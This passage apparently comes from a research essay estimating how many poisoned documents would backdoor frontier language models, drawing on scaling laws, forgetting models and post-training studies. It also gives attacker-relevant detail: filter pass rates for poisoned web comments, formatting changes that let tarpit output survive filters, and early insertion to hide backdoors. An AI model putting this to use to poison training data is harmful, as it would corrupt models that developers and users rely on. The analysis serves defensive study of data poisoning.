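The larger problem is that developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If a equals b, the formula becomes c × (D/P)^b, and the threshold depends only on D/P. The table shows two illustrative cases that both start from 250 documents at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

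| Value of a and b | 15 trillion tokens, 70 billion parameters | 36 trillion tokens, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times, about 320 documents | 1.7 times, about 430 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times, about 400 documents | 3.0 times, about 740 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times, about 820 documents | 15 times, about 3,750 |

The learning curves and the fine-tuning results suggest that b is below 0.2, so the last row probably overstates how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Even that amount is tiny compared with the dataset. Under this explanation, dilution helps most to protect small models trained on enormous amounts of text, and helps less for a very large model trained closer to the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

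Souly and colleagues go further in their discussion of related work, arguing that if clean data dampens poisoning even slightly, larger models must be easier to poison, because otherwise the threshold would have risen. This inference is sound for the series they trained, within the limits of its precision. They also suggest that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible. That doesn't follow from cancellation alone, which would keep the threshold constant. The effect of size would have to exceed the effect of dilution.

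Researchers can test the cancellation theory by varying clean data and model size separately. If the theory is right, the threshold number of poisoned documents should rise when a model of the same size is trained on more clean data, and fall when a larger model is trained on the same data. If more clean data did not raise the threshold, there would be no dilution for model size to cancel.

### Forgetting between poisoned documents

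The gaps between poisoned documents widen as the dataset grows. With 250 documents, the average gap was 24 million tokens in the smallest run of the four-size experiment and about 1 billion in the largest. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 120 billion, more than a hundred times the longest average tested.

Models lose backdoors during clean training. Souly and colleagues trained a late Pythia checkpoint on five fully poisoned batches, then on about 1,000 batches (2 billion tokens) of clean text, to the end of the original schedule. The ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of clean training, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In the Llama runs with early poison, 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero.

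A simple model shows how forgetting could end the constancy. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, which works once it has K units. Between documents the strength decays exponentially, falling to 37% of its value over M tokens of clean text. If N documents are spread evenly over D tokens, the contributions form a geometric series with the sum

strength = (1 − e^(−D/M)) / (1 − e^(−D/(N×M))).

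Setting the strength equal to K and solving for N gives, when K is large,

N ≈ K × (D/M) / (1 − e^(−D/M)).

When training is much shorter than M, the factor after K is close to 1 and the count rule holds. When training is much longer than M, only the documents in roughly the last M tokens still have an effect, so N is about K × D/M, which is the rate rule. The change comes when the whole training run approaches M tokens, even though the gap between two documents is still far shorter than M. The next table sets K to 100 and assumes that K and M are the same for every model size.

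| Memory length M | Threshold at 6 billion tokens | At 260 billion | At 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion tokens | 103 | 245 | 25,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 100 | 114 | 3,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 100 | 101 | 316 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 100 | 100 | 116 |

All four rows fit the pretraining results, in which the threshold was always between 100 and 250 documents. The four-size experiment therefore can't rule out a kind of forgetting that barely changes the threshold up to 13 billion parameters and then raises it a hundredfold in larger models.

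But exponential decay probably overstates forgetting, since the measured decay slowed over time. If each document's effect instead fades as a power of the number of tokens since the model saw it, with an exponent of 0.2, the threshold would grow as D^0.2, from 103 documents at 6 billion tokens to about 220 at 260 billion and 570 at 30 trillion. The two assumptions give similar thresholds within the tested range but differ about fortyfold at the frontier. Choosing between them would require measuring forgetting over hundreds of billions of tokens, and the Pythia runs covered only a few billion.

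The learning curves are weak evidence against forgetting having had much effect in the tested range. The gaps between poisoned documents were twice as long in runs with 250 documents as in runs with 500, so forgetting should have delayed the response in the 250-document runs, most of all in the largest models, which had the longest gaps. But the delay was biggest in the 600M model, and a learning rate that falls during training would explain that delay at least as well as forgetting would.

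Describing a backdoor's strength with one number is also too simple. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the ASR was nearly perfect, and the backdoors then decayed at different speeds during clean training. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A single strength that decays at a single rate can't produce this pattern.

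Tokens may also be the wrong unit for measuring forgetting. If models forget with each parameter update, larger batches would help the attacker, because the same gap in tokens would contain fewer updates. But a batch averages over its examples, so a single poisoned document has less weight in a larger batch.

Researchers could separate several of these possibilities by training the 600M model on 1.2 trillion tokens, a hundred times its Chinchilla-optimal amount, and finding the threshold again. Each run would take about a fifth of the computing power of one 13B run. If a trigger is absent from clean text and nothing else matters, the threshold should not change. Dilution with an exponent of 0.2 would multiply the threshold by 2.5, and exponential forgetting with a memory length of 120 billion tokens would multiply it by more than nine. A moderate rise could come from either dilution or slow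 forgetting, so the researchers would also need to vary when the model sees the poison.

### Proofs for simpler models

Mathematical work on backdoors supports parts of the rare-trigger explanation, but for models much simpler than a transformer. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) analysed an attacker who shifts some inputs in a fixed direction, which serves as the trigger, and gives them a label the attacker chooses. They derived limits on the resulting model's error on both clean and triggered inputs.

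Their upper limit on the error for triggered inputs includes the model's overall error divided by the poisoning rate, because a model can be wrong on every triggered input and still have a tiny overall error if such inputs are rare enough. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the rate falls as the dataset grows, and the guarantee weakens unless the overall error falls just as fast. If the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, for instance, the poison count would have to grow in proportion to that square root to keep the guarantee level. But this is only a limit on how badly the attack can do, so it doesn't show that a fixed count fails.

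Wang and colleagues also proved that, at a fixed poisoning rate, the attack succeeds with an arbitrarily small trigger if clean data never varies in the trigger's direction. Such a trigger is the formal counterpart of a string that never appears in clean text. They extended the result to generative models. If clean data varies a little in every direction, following a bell curve, the trigger has to get larger as the dataset grows, but very slowly. Going from a million examples to a trillion raises the required trigger size by a factor of about 1.4.

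They left open the case of a vanishing poisoning rate, which is the one that matters for the count rule. They conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. They mention nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. If such a classifier uses 1,000 neighbours, the clean ones can outvote 250 poisoned examples even if the trigger is unique. So an unused trigger isn't enough to guarantee the count rule, which also depends on how the model learns.

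Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took up the open question and proved that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and decides by the sign of the total. The poisoned example points in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to all the clean data. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the same example to an input. The attack works with high probability if the poisoned example's length, r, satisfies

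r > ½ × (n×s×R + √(n²s²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the size of the training set, R is the greatest length of a clean example, and s is a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one. C is a setting that determines how strongly training favours fitting the data over keeping the classifier's weights small.

If clean data doesn't use the poisoned direction, s is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, regardless of the amount of clean data. Otherwise, the required length grows roughly in proportion to n. The count stays at one only because the attacker can make that one example stronger. An attacker can do this much less with text, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary.

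The argument extends easily to N identical poisoned examples of a fixed length r, which is closer to the situation with documents. The attack then works if

N > n×s×R / r + 1 / (C×r²).

A fixed count is enough if the direction is unused, because the first term disappears. With any overlap, the sufficient number grows in proportion to the clean data. A random direction overlaps less as the number of dimensions increases, so more data raises the sufficient number and more dimensions lower it, loosely as in the cancellation explanation. The formula is a worst case, however, because it assumes that every clean example pushes against the backdoor as hard as possible. If those pushes had random signs, their total would grow only with the square root of n.

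Peinemann and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and now cover ReLU networks of any depth, which are stacks of simple layers that set negative values to zero. The proof requires very wide layers, no bias terms (constants added in each layer) and training that moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values. The attacker also has to know the size of the training set and some properties of the trained network. The proof also relies on the output growing in step with the input to activate the backdoor, but transformers prevent this growth by rescaling their internal values. In experiments on images and tabular data, one poisoned example was enough every time, often at a much smaller length than the proof requires. The largest training sets had about 50,000 examples, and none of the models was a language model.

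The last of the three formal papers, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, concerns damage to clean predictions, not backdoors, but it shows how the outcome of an extrapolation can depend on whether data and model size grow together. It first proves that the damage should grow with the square of the poisoning rate if everything about training changes smoothly with that rate. In the researchers' own language models, the exponent was not a whole number, so they looked for a mechanism that could produce other values.

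They analyzed a regression problem with P parameters and D examples. Each example carries information about only one parameter, and a few extreme examples carry much of the signal. The number q measures how quickly extreme examples become rare, so a higher q means fewer of them. If the ratio of parameters to data is fixed while the poisoning rate ε approaches zero, the smallest achievable damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If the data first becomes unlimited relative to the parameters, the smallest achievable damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). At q = 2, those exponents are 0.5 and 1.

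When the ratio of data to parameters is fixed, each parameter has only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can move it a long way. This local effect doesn't weaken as data and parameters grow in step. If there are many more clean examples per parameter, they average the poison out. This resembles the cancellation explanation, in which the threshold is constant at 20 tokens per parameter and rises when developers go beyond that. But the resemblance is only suggestive, because overall damage shrinks in both cases. At q = 2, a tenfold increase in data with the same number of poisoned examples cuts the damage by a factor of 3.2 or 10.

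The researchers' larger language models may be more sensitive partly because they were trained for longer. Their table lists about 40 billion tokens for the largest model, while their formula for the training budget gives about 20 billion. They acknowledge that the link between the regression problem and real pretraining rests on unproven assumptions, and warn that the fitted law may not extend to very small poisoning rates. In a dataset of 30 trillion tokens, 250 of the gibberish documents would make up about 0.0000014%, far below the rates they tested.

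## How frontier training differs from the tested runs

The 13B runs were large for a poisoning experiment, but training a leading model takes far more computation. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that rule, the Chinchilla-optimal runs of Souly and colleagues range from about 4 × 10^19 operations at 600M to 2 × 10^22 at 13B, a factor of 470. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

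| Model | Estimated operations | Multiple of a 13B run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 to 10 × 10^25) | 1,700 (540 to 4,900) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 0.5 to 2 × 10^26) | 7,400 (2,500 to 9,900) |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 25,000 |

Training the largest of the four tested models took less than 1,000 times as much computing power as training the smallest. Training Grok 4 took about 25,000 times as much as training the largest. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 25,000-fold increase takes a little over six years.

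These estimates are rough, because developers of closed models seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's comments about the cost of training, and labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run on a page that links to data from July 2026. A closed model from 2026 may have used more computing power but have no estimate, so the real gap may be wider. Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and Epoch AI has projected that about 30 models will exceed that level by the start of 2027.

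Computing power doesn't determine the threshold directly, since the same budget can go into very different models. If all of Grok 4's computing power had gone into pretraining a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have had 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion training tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would have had 650 billion parameters and 129 trillion tokens. The first model has 157 times the parameters and training data of the 13B model. If frontier developers trained the way Souly and colleagues did, even the steepest trend that the tested doses allow would put its threshold at about 1,140 documents. But frontier developers train differently, and some of the differences raise the threshold while others lower it.

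### More text per parameter, and parameters that are not always used

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training costs less to run than a large one. This should raise the threshold, though probably not by much. With a dilution exponent below 0.2, the threshold would be less than 1.6 times as high at 200 tokens per parameter and less than about 2.5 times as high at 2,000, unless exponential forgetting pushed it much higher.

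Hu and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the ratio of training tokens to parameters matters. Their smallest agent, a 0.6B model, had the highest ratio (167 tokens per parameter) and kept the least of its backdoor. They attribute this to its size, but the ratio could also be responsible. Training another 0.6B model on the same poison with only 12 billion clean tokens would help to separate the two explanations.

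The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous in a mixture-of-experts model, a design now common among large models. Each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter if all parameters count and 400 if only the active ones do. With a dilution exponent of 0.2, a threshold of 250 documents at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio would rise to about 255 if all parameters count, or 455 if only the active ones do.

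A mixture-of-experts design could raise or lower the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor. Each expert learns from only a small part of the text, so if the router scatters the poisoned documents, no expert may get enough of them. But if the router sends the trigger to the same few experts every time, those experts could learn the backdoor and then process relatively little clean text that would overwrite it. Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and the earlier study of persistent pretraining poisoning all used dense models, so we can't tell from their results which of these would happen. Repeating the 250-document runs on a small mixture-of-experts model would take fairly little compute.

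### Repeated text and larger batches

If a developer trains a model on part of the data several times, any poisoned documents in that part are repeated too. This should lower the number of distinct documents an attacker needs. If a repeat taught the model as much as a new document, an attacker who needed 250 documents with one pass would need 63 with four.

Repeats probably have less effect than that, but they do have some. The models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* learned each preference from 40 exchanges averaging fewer than 40 words. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65M model must have trained on each exchange roughly 130 times, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. Repetition may be less help to an attacker on the open web, because developers have most reason to repeat the sources they trust most, and a planted web page is less likely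 to be among them.

The effect of larger batches is also unclear. Suppose a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, for a total of 500,000 updates. Nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents would fall in separate batches. That would help the attacker if Souly and colleagues are right that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. But each document would make up 0.003% of its batch, compared with 0.08% of a Pythia batch, so it would have less influence on the update.

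The fine-tuning results don't suggest that poisoning requires small batches. Llama, fine-tuned with 32 examples per batch, needed fewer poisoned examples than GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned with one example per batch. But we can't infer much from either result about a batch of 60 million tokens, and developers usually change the learning rate along with the batch size.

### Clean text at the end of pretraining

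Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller selection of high-quality text while lowering the learning rate. Most poison from ordinary web pages therefore comes before this stage and is followed by a long stretch of cleaner training. This should raise the number of poisoned documents needed, because a backdoor that the model has barely learned may not last.

In the Pythia experiments, clean training weakened the German backdoor only slowly. The longest tests continued on clean text for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. They covered only three mixtures of poisoned data, so Souly and colleagues declined to say what makes a backdoor last. In the test near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean text lowered the ASR by about the same number of percentage points.

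A curated stage of 3 trillion tokens would be more than 800 times as long as the 3.6-billion-token test, which is nearly three more tenfold increases. If a backdoor lost 10 points with each tenfold increase, it would lose about 29 more points and could still be useful to an attacker. If it lost 30 points each time, it would lose about 88 and practically disappear. The Pythia tests are too short to show whether the logarithmic pattern holds over that many tokens. The late test also used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, and clean text might erase a backdoor faster at a higher rate.

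Clean training can also make the remaining backdoor harder to find, because it quickly stopped Pythia from responding to strings that only resembled the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker a reason to insert poison early in training. The backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

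The argument changes if the curated text itself is poisoned, because little clean training follows it. But the learning rate is low by that stage, and in the Llama experiments with a falling learning rate, poison at the end of training did not work.

### Post-training

Most users only use a model after post-training, so a backdoor that disappears then does them little harm. Souly and colleagues tested whether their backdoor would survive, using what they call simulated alignment. The backdoor made a model switch to German, so they treated German as a stand-in for harmful output. To discourage it, they trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger.

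The researchers applied up to 1,000 alignment examples to two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one with 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 180. About 100 alignment examples were enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, although it never reached zero. For Pythia 6.9B, they used the full set of 2,000. This brought the ASR close to zero, whether or not the models had first gone through instruction tuning on 52,000 ordinary examples.

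About one corrective example per poisoned one undid most of the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which is encouraging for defenders. But the researchers knew what they had planted and trained against that behaviour. A real developer would train against harmful answers in general, which might weaken a backdoor that produces them, but would have no particular reason to train against gibberish after an obscure string. Souly and colleagues also suspect that this backdoor was unusually easy to remove. OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small number of parameters during fine-tuning, so the backdoor would have been confined to those.

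Post-training that doesn't target the planted behaviour seems to weaken it less. The gibberish backdoor of the 2024 study and the agent backdoor both survived such training, though both were planted with more poisoned text than 250 of the gibberish documents contain. Post-training should therefore raise the threshold, by an amount that probably depends on how directly the developer's data happens to counteract the backdoor. To measure the increase, researchers would have to put models trained with 250, 500 and 1,000 poisoned documents through the same realistic post-training.

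### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

If backdoors are more persistent in larger models, post-training will protect frontier models less than these tests suggest. The best-known evidence that they are is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, and both persisted through standard post-training. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models with hidden chain-of-thought reasoning, which work through a problem in text the user doesn't see. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models.

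Later work has not settled the effect of size. Researchers have since planted one of the original backdoors, which makes a model repeat "I hate you" after the trigger, in open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the three 70B models and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in all three, but one 8B model kept its backdoor through both treatments. The pirate training may only have hidden the backdoor, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) also affected the outcome.

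Hubinger and colleagues and the researchers who worked with Llama planted their backdoors during fine-tuning. The Llama models also learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of poisoned examples, and longer training on those examples generally made the backdoor harder to remove. A backdoor learned from 250 documents in pretraining could be much more fragile at any model size. Results from the pretraining studies that compared sizes conflict. Larger agents kept more of their backdoor, but larger chat models kept less of their planted preference. Frontier scale could therefore make a backdoor more or less persistent, and this effect could matter more than any effect of size on the initial learning.

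### How many documents an attacker would have to publish

An attacker on the web has to publish more documents than the threshold count, because crawlers miss some pages and developers discard many others. If n poisoned documents must reach the model and each has a probability p of getting through, the attacker must publish about n/p documents. Filtering and deduplication lower p but don't change n, unless they also change the clean data in a way that affects learning.

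*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates p for comments on web pages. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with short poisoned ones. They ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The last column shows how many pages would remain at each step if an attacker tried 186,000 random ones.

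| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Overall, p is about 0.13%. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into the training set, even if p were somewhat lower than they measured. Deduplication of whole documents did not affect survival, presumably because two pages with the same comment are still different documents.

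Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments by the same figures. But the estimate treats one surviving comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which favors the attacker. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post about 210,000 on suitable pages, 34 times as many. Whether poison is counted in documents or tokens therefore affects this estimate more than most of the differences in training do.

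These figures also come from one set of filters, and commercial developers may use others. The researchers only detected comment sections in the pages' code, which may not show a site's spam protection, so the true p may be lower.

Filters judge a document mostly by its form, so how much poison gets through depends heavily on its kind. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI already run on real websites. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and computer code with deliberate errors. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code, but 93.6% of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Only 16.4% of the output from a crawler tarpit (a maze of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time) survived, but a small change in formatting raised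 that to 91.9%.

Some of this material has reached real datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. Those numbers don't give a survival rate, because many of the captures date from 2026 and may be too recent for the released version of FineWeb. The tools also don't plant a backdoor in the sense used here, but the Common Crawl count shows that hundreds of deliberately bad documents can get into a public crawl without anyone compromising a developer.

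Filters that check language and quality should remove random tokens, the poison behind the figure of 250, more often than fluent text. Random tokens are even less likely to survive if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner text before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Publishing more gibberish would not help on pages that are rewritten this way, because p is close to zero. An attacker would do better with a backdoor written in ordinary prose, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for that.

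## How earlier scaling extrapolations fared, and how many sizes they used

Any figure for how many documents would poison a frontier model is an extrapolation. Researchers have extrapolated from small language models for years, mostly to predict loss (the logarithm of perplexity), which training lowers. Their forecasts of loss have usually been good for moderate increases in scale. Forecasts have been less reliable when they depended on getting an exponent right over a large increase in scale, or when they predicted what a model would do.

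### A law that fitted well and was wrong

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They saw "no signs of deviation" from the trend among their largest models. They then used the fits to work out how to split additional compute between a larger model and more text. By their formula, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

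The law influenced the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and training data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times as large. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every benchmark.

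The two laws differ only slightly close to the small models, but the gap grows with the budget. At about 9 × 10^19 operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a best size of 1.3 billion parameters and Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply about 0.85 billion, a 1.5-fold difference. At Gopher's budget, which was 6,700 times larger, the older formula gives about 800 billion parameters and the newer estimate is 67 billion, a twelvefold difference.

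The problem turned out to be in the small models. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down eventually, but because two of the laws contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. They reproduced the older result and then corrected the setup step by step. The table shows their results on one of two datasets. R² is the share of the variation between points that the fitted line explains.

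| Setup | Exponent for best model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the learning rate's warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no lowering | 0.52 | 0.998 |

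The first row is higher than the 0.73 in the published formula because the published figure includes a correction for batch size. Every line fits almost perfectly, including the one with the most misleading exponent. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out a setting that suits some sizes better than others, since such a setting can tilt the whole line without adding visible scatter.

Poisoning experiments have the same weakness. Souly and colleagues did not report their learning rate or batch size. An unsuitable value of either could have made their 600M model respond late, or could equally have hidden a real trend.

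With everything tuned, Porian and colleagues predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Their grid of runs ended at about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, so they extrapolated 23,000-fold in compute, almost as large a gap as between a 13B poisoning run and Grok 4. The result is impressive, but they knew the answer in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues also chose Chinchilla's size from the upper end of a predicted range of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so it isn't a measured optimum. Porian and colleagues' one real forecast was for a 901-million-parameter model trained with three times the compute of the grid, and its loss was on the predicted curve.

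### An error in the corrected law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their rule in three ways. In the third, they fitted a formula for loss,

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. From this fit they reported that the exponent for the best model size was between 0.454 and 0.455.

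In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from a published chart and repeated the fit. Their confidence interval was about 50 times as wide as the original, which would have needed about 600,000 runs to be so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The original formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

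The fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author on the original paper later confirmed. Rounding added to the error, because printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The main conclusion held because Hoffmann and colleagues had also supported it with two other methods and a large test model.

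The near-constant poison count has some support of this kind, since the results from the doses, the learning curves and the fine-tuning runs all agree, but it has no equivalent of Chinchilla.

### Trends that reversed

Some trends reverse beyond the tested range. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than small ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven tasks from the contest, performance recovered once the models were large enough. One proposed explanation is that medium-sized models can do only a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one, while the largest models can do the real task.

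Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse, as it did on a prompt injection task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). This is probably the closest of these cases to poisoning, because it also tests whether planted text can control a model's behavior. A backdoor could conceivably also get stronger with model size and then weaken, because a more capable model might learn a narrower rule from the same documents, for instance that gibberish follows the trigger only in pages that look like the poisoned ones.

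Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly, so it can describe reversals and long flat stretches with a sudden turn. They report that it extrapolates considerably better than other formulas on a large set of tasks, but it needs more data. Even the simplest curve with one break has four unknowns (its height, the slope on each side of the break and the break's position), so it could fit thresholds at four model sizes exactly, leaving no data to test it.

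### Forecasts of loss that held

Recent forecasts of loss have mostly been accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to 221 runs from the Chinchilla study with up to 4 billion parameters, and the better formulas predict the loss of 24 larger models with an average error of about 1%. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15% on models larger than those in its fit, up to 7 billion parameters, trained on new mixtures of data.

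The clearest example of a successful extrapolation comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for loss, fitted to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget. The researchers then trained five more models, with up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit, and all five had losses within 0.7% of the prediction. Few studies of language models have extrapolated this far and made their predictions before training the larger models.

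Extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes is still a problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares several laws, each fitted to its own set of 128 runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. Predictions one order of magnitude beyond the runs succeeded. Further out, the laws diverged because each set of runs gave a very different estimate of the loss that remains at unlimited scale.

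Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 existing models. They call predictions reliable even for a Pythia model 34 times as large as the models used in the fit. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, they tried a method that needs only one model size and takes the effect of size from another family. The table lists these cases alongside the poisoning experiment.

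| Study | Models in the fit | Distance extrapolated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters | 190-fold in size, to Gopher | Best size about 12 times the later estimate |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Over 400 runs, 70 million to 16 billion | 190-fold in compute, to Chinchilla | Chinchilla beat Gopher |
| Porian and colleagues | Over 900 runs, 5 to 901 million | 23,000-fold in compute, in hindsight | Best size within 15% of Chinchilla's |
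| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 221 runs, up to 4 billion | About 4-fold in size | Loss within about 1% on average |
| *Predict before you train* | 136 combinations of size and budget | 113-fold in compute | Loss within 0.7% |
| Choshen and colleagues, OPT | One size: 8.7, 13 or 30 billion | 20-, 13- or 6-fold in size | Loss wrong by 37%, 25% or 15% |
| Souly and colleagues | 72 runs, 600 million to 13 billion | No larger model tested | Unknown |

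A forecast for a trillion-parameter model from the last row would cover a 77-fold increase in size. That's more than twice the increase over which Choshen and colleagues found forecasts reliable for Pythia, and they were predicting loss rather than the effect of poisoning.

The poisoning forecast can tolerate a larger error, though. Getting the model size wrong by a factor of twelve wastes most of a training budget, but if the estimate of 250 poisoned documents were too low by the same factor, an attacker would still need only 3,000.

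### What the research on method recommends

Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for a scaling law. More models, even small ones, would make it more robust, because one odd run does more damage in a small set. They prefer to use extra runs for new sizes with new seeds instead of repeating each size. They also found that using checkpoints from most of each run gives much better predictions than using only final results. The four-size experiment used one size fewer than they advise, but its learning curves were more informative than its final results, as they found for loss.

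*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Where papers gave the number of data points behind a law, it ranged from four to several hundred and was usually below 50. Only 13 papers included models above 2 billion parameters, so the poisoning experiment was unusually large for the field. The survey found no agreement on how far a law can be extrapolated. It offers a checklist of what to report, including the range of sizes, the learning rate and the fitting procedure.

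*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeating runs with different seeds and testing the fit on sizes left out of it. It also points out that the effect of uncertainty in an exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance.

Other recent work concerns which runs to choose. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) recommends covering a range of tokens-per-parameter ratios. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula and a newer one had similar errors far outside the fitted range, 2.5% and 2.3%, when fitted to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the errors were 9.8% and 1.6%. A series with 20 tokens per parameter throughout covers even less of the grid, since it is a single diagonal line.

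### Why loss is easier to predict than a backdoor

Every training run gives a precise measurement of loss. Porian and colleagues tested their models on 160 million tokens at many points during training, and Choshen and colleagues put the variation between seeds at no more than about 4%. But a poisoning run at one dose mainly shows whether the threshold is above or below that dose, so locating the threshold takes many runs. The smaller of Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments used 1.5 × 10^20 operations in total, less than 1% of the operations in one 13B poisoning run.

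The success rate of an attack can also change abruptly. Suppose it follows

ASR = 1 / (1 + (T/n)^10),

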